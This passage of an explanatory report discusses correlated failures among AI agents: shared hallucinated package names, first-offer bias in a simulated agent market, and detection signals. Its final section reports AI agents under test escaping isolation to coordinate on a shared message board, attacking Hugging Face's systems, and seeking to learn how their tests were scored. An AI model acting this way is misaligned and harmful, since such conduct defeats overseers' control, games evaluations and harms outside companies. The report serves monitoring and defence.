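Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from four companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363).

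Churilov suggests two causes. The models may have learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name, or they may extend a real naming convention too far. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a real package's name, so people might make some of the same mistakes.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found less repetition in code from real conversations with chatbots. In its sample from newer models, 21 of 325 JavaScript packages were invented, and each appeared only once. The difference may be because Churilov gave every model the same requests, while people in real conversations ask for different things. A company that gives a thousand agents similar programming tasks would be closer to Churilov's experiment. Neither study tested agents that can check whether a package exists before installing it.

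This kind of lockstep can do harm even when the agents don't act at the same time. A malicious package can infect one computer a day for a year, and a count of installations per minute would show nothing unusual. A registry could count how many different users request a name that does not exist, and block the most popular names before an attacker registers them. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others.

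### Buying from whoever answers first

Purchasing agents can share a habit as well as a mistake. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses run by other agents. Each customer agent had to find the cheapest business that met all its requirements for a meal or building work. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

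Most models also contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Longer lists of search results made their choices worse. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Suppose 1,000 agents want the same product and ten sellers offer it. If the agents chose at random, each seller would get about 100 orders. If one seller always answered first, and agents were ten times as likely to choose the first offer as any other, that seller would get 10/19 of the orders, or about 526. If they were 30 times as likely, it would get about 769. With only 200 items in stock, it could not fill most of its orders, while other sellers would still have plenty.

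The experiment did not test this case. Bansal and colleagues deliberately gave customers different orders, so the agents had little reason to crowd into one business. The first seller to answer might also differ between customers, which would spread the purchases out. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Still, the result suggests that a monitor should record the sequence in which agents receive offers, since it could be the common input.

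### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In the largest documented case of agents acting together outside markets, the agents communicated with one another and did not just behave alike independently. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had tried to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that their main goal was to learn how OpenAI was scoring their tests.

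A common input probably helped bring the agents together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents were therefore stuck on the same problems and had similar reasons to look for help.

Once the agents could communicate, they often took on different tasks, with some looking for weaknesses while others searched for passwords or organised the work. Under a measure that counted only identical actions, this division of labour could have looked like independence. Grouping the agents by target would have worked better, because hundreds of them targeted the same outside company.

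The simplest signal was that the agents were in contact at all. Isolated agents normally exchange no messages, so even two doing so would have justified an alarm. More than 50 joined the board within hours of its first message, but they were too small a share of the tens of thousands of agents to change average behaviour much. Load was another signal, because on 4 July sustained activity by agents had knocked out the shared internal service they were using to communicate.

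Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to such a board, but they decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A better statistic would have helped only if it had led staff to stop the test.

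Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack on its systems, spread across many short-lived virtual computers. A detector that needed each attacker to keep one identity for a week would have worked poorly on these events. Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting separate security signals on its own systems. When it published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them to the attack until 20 July.
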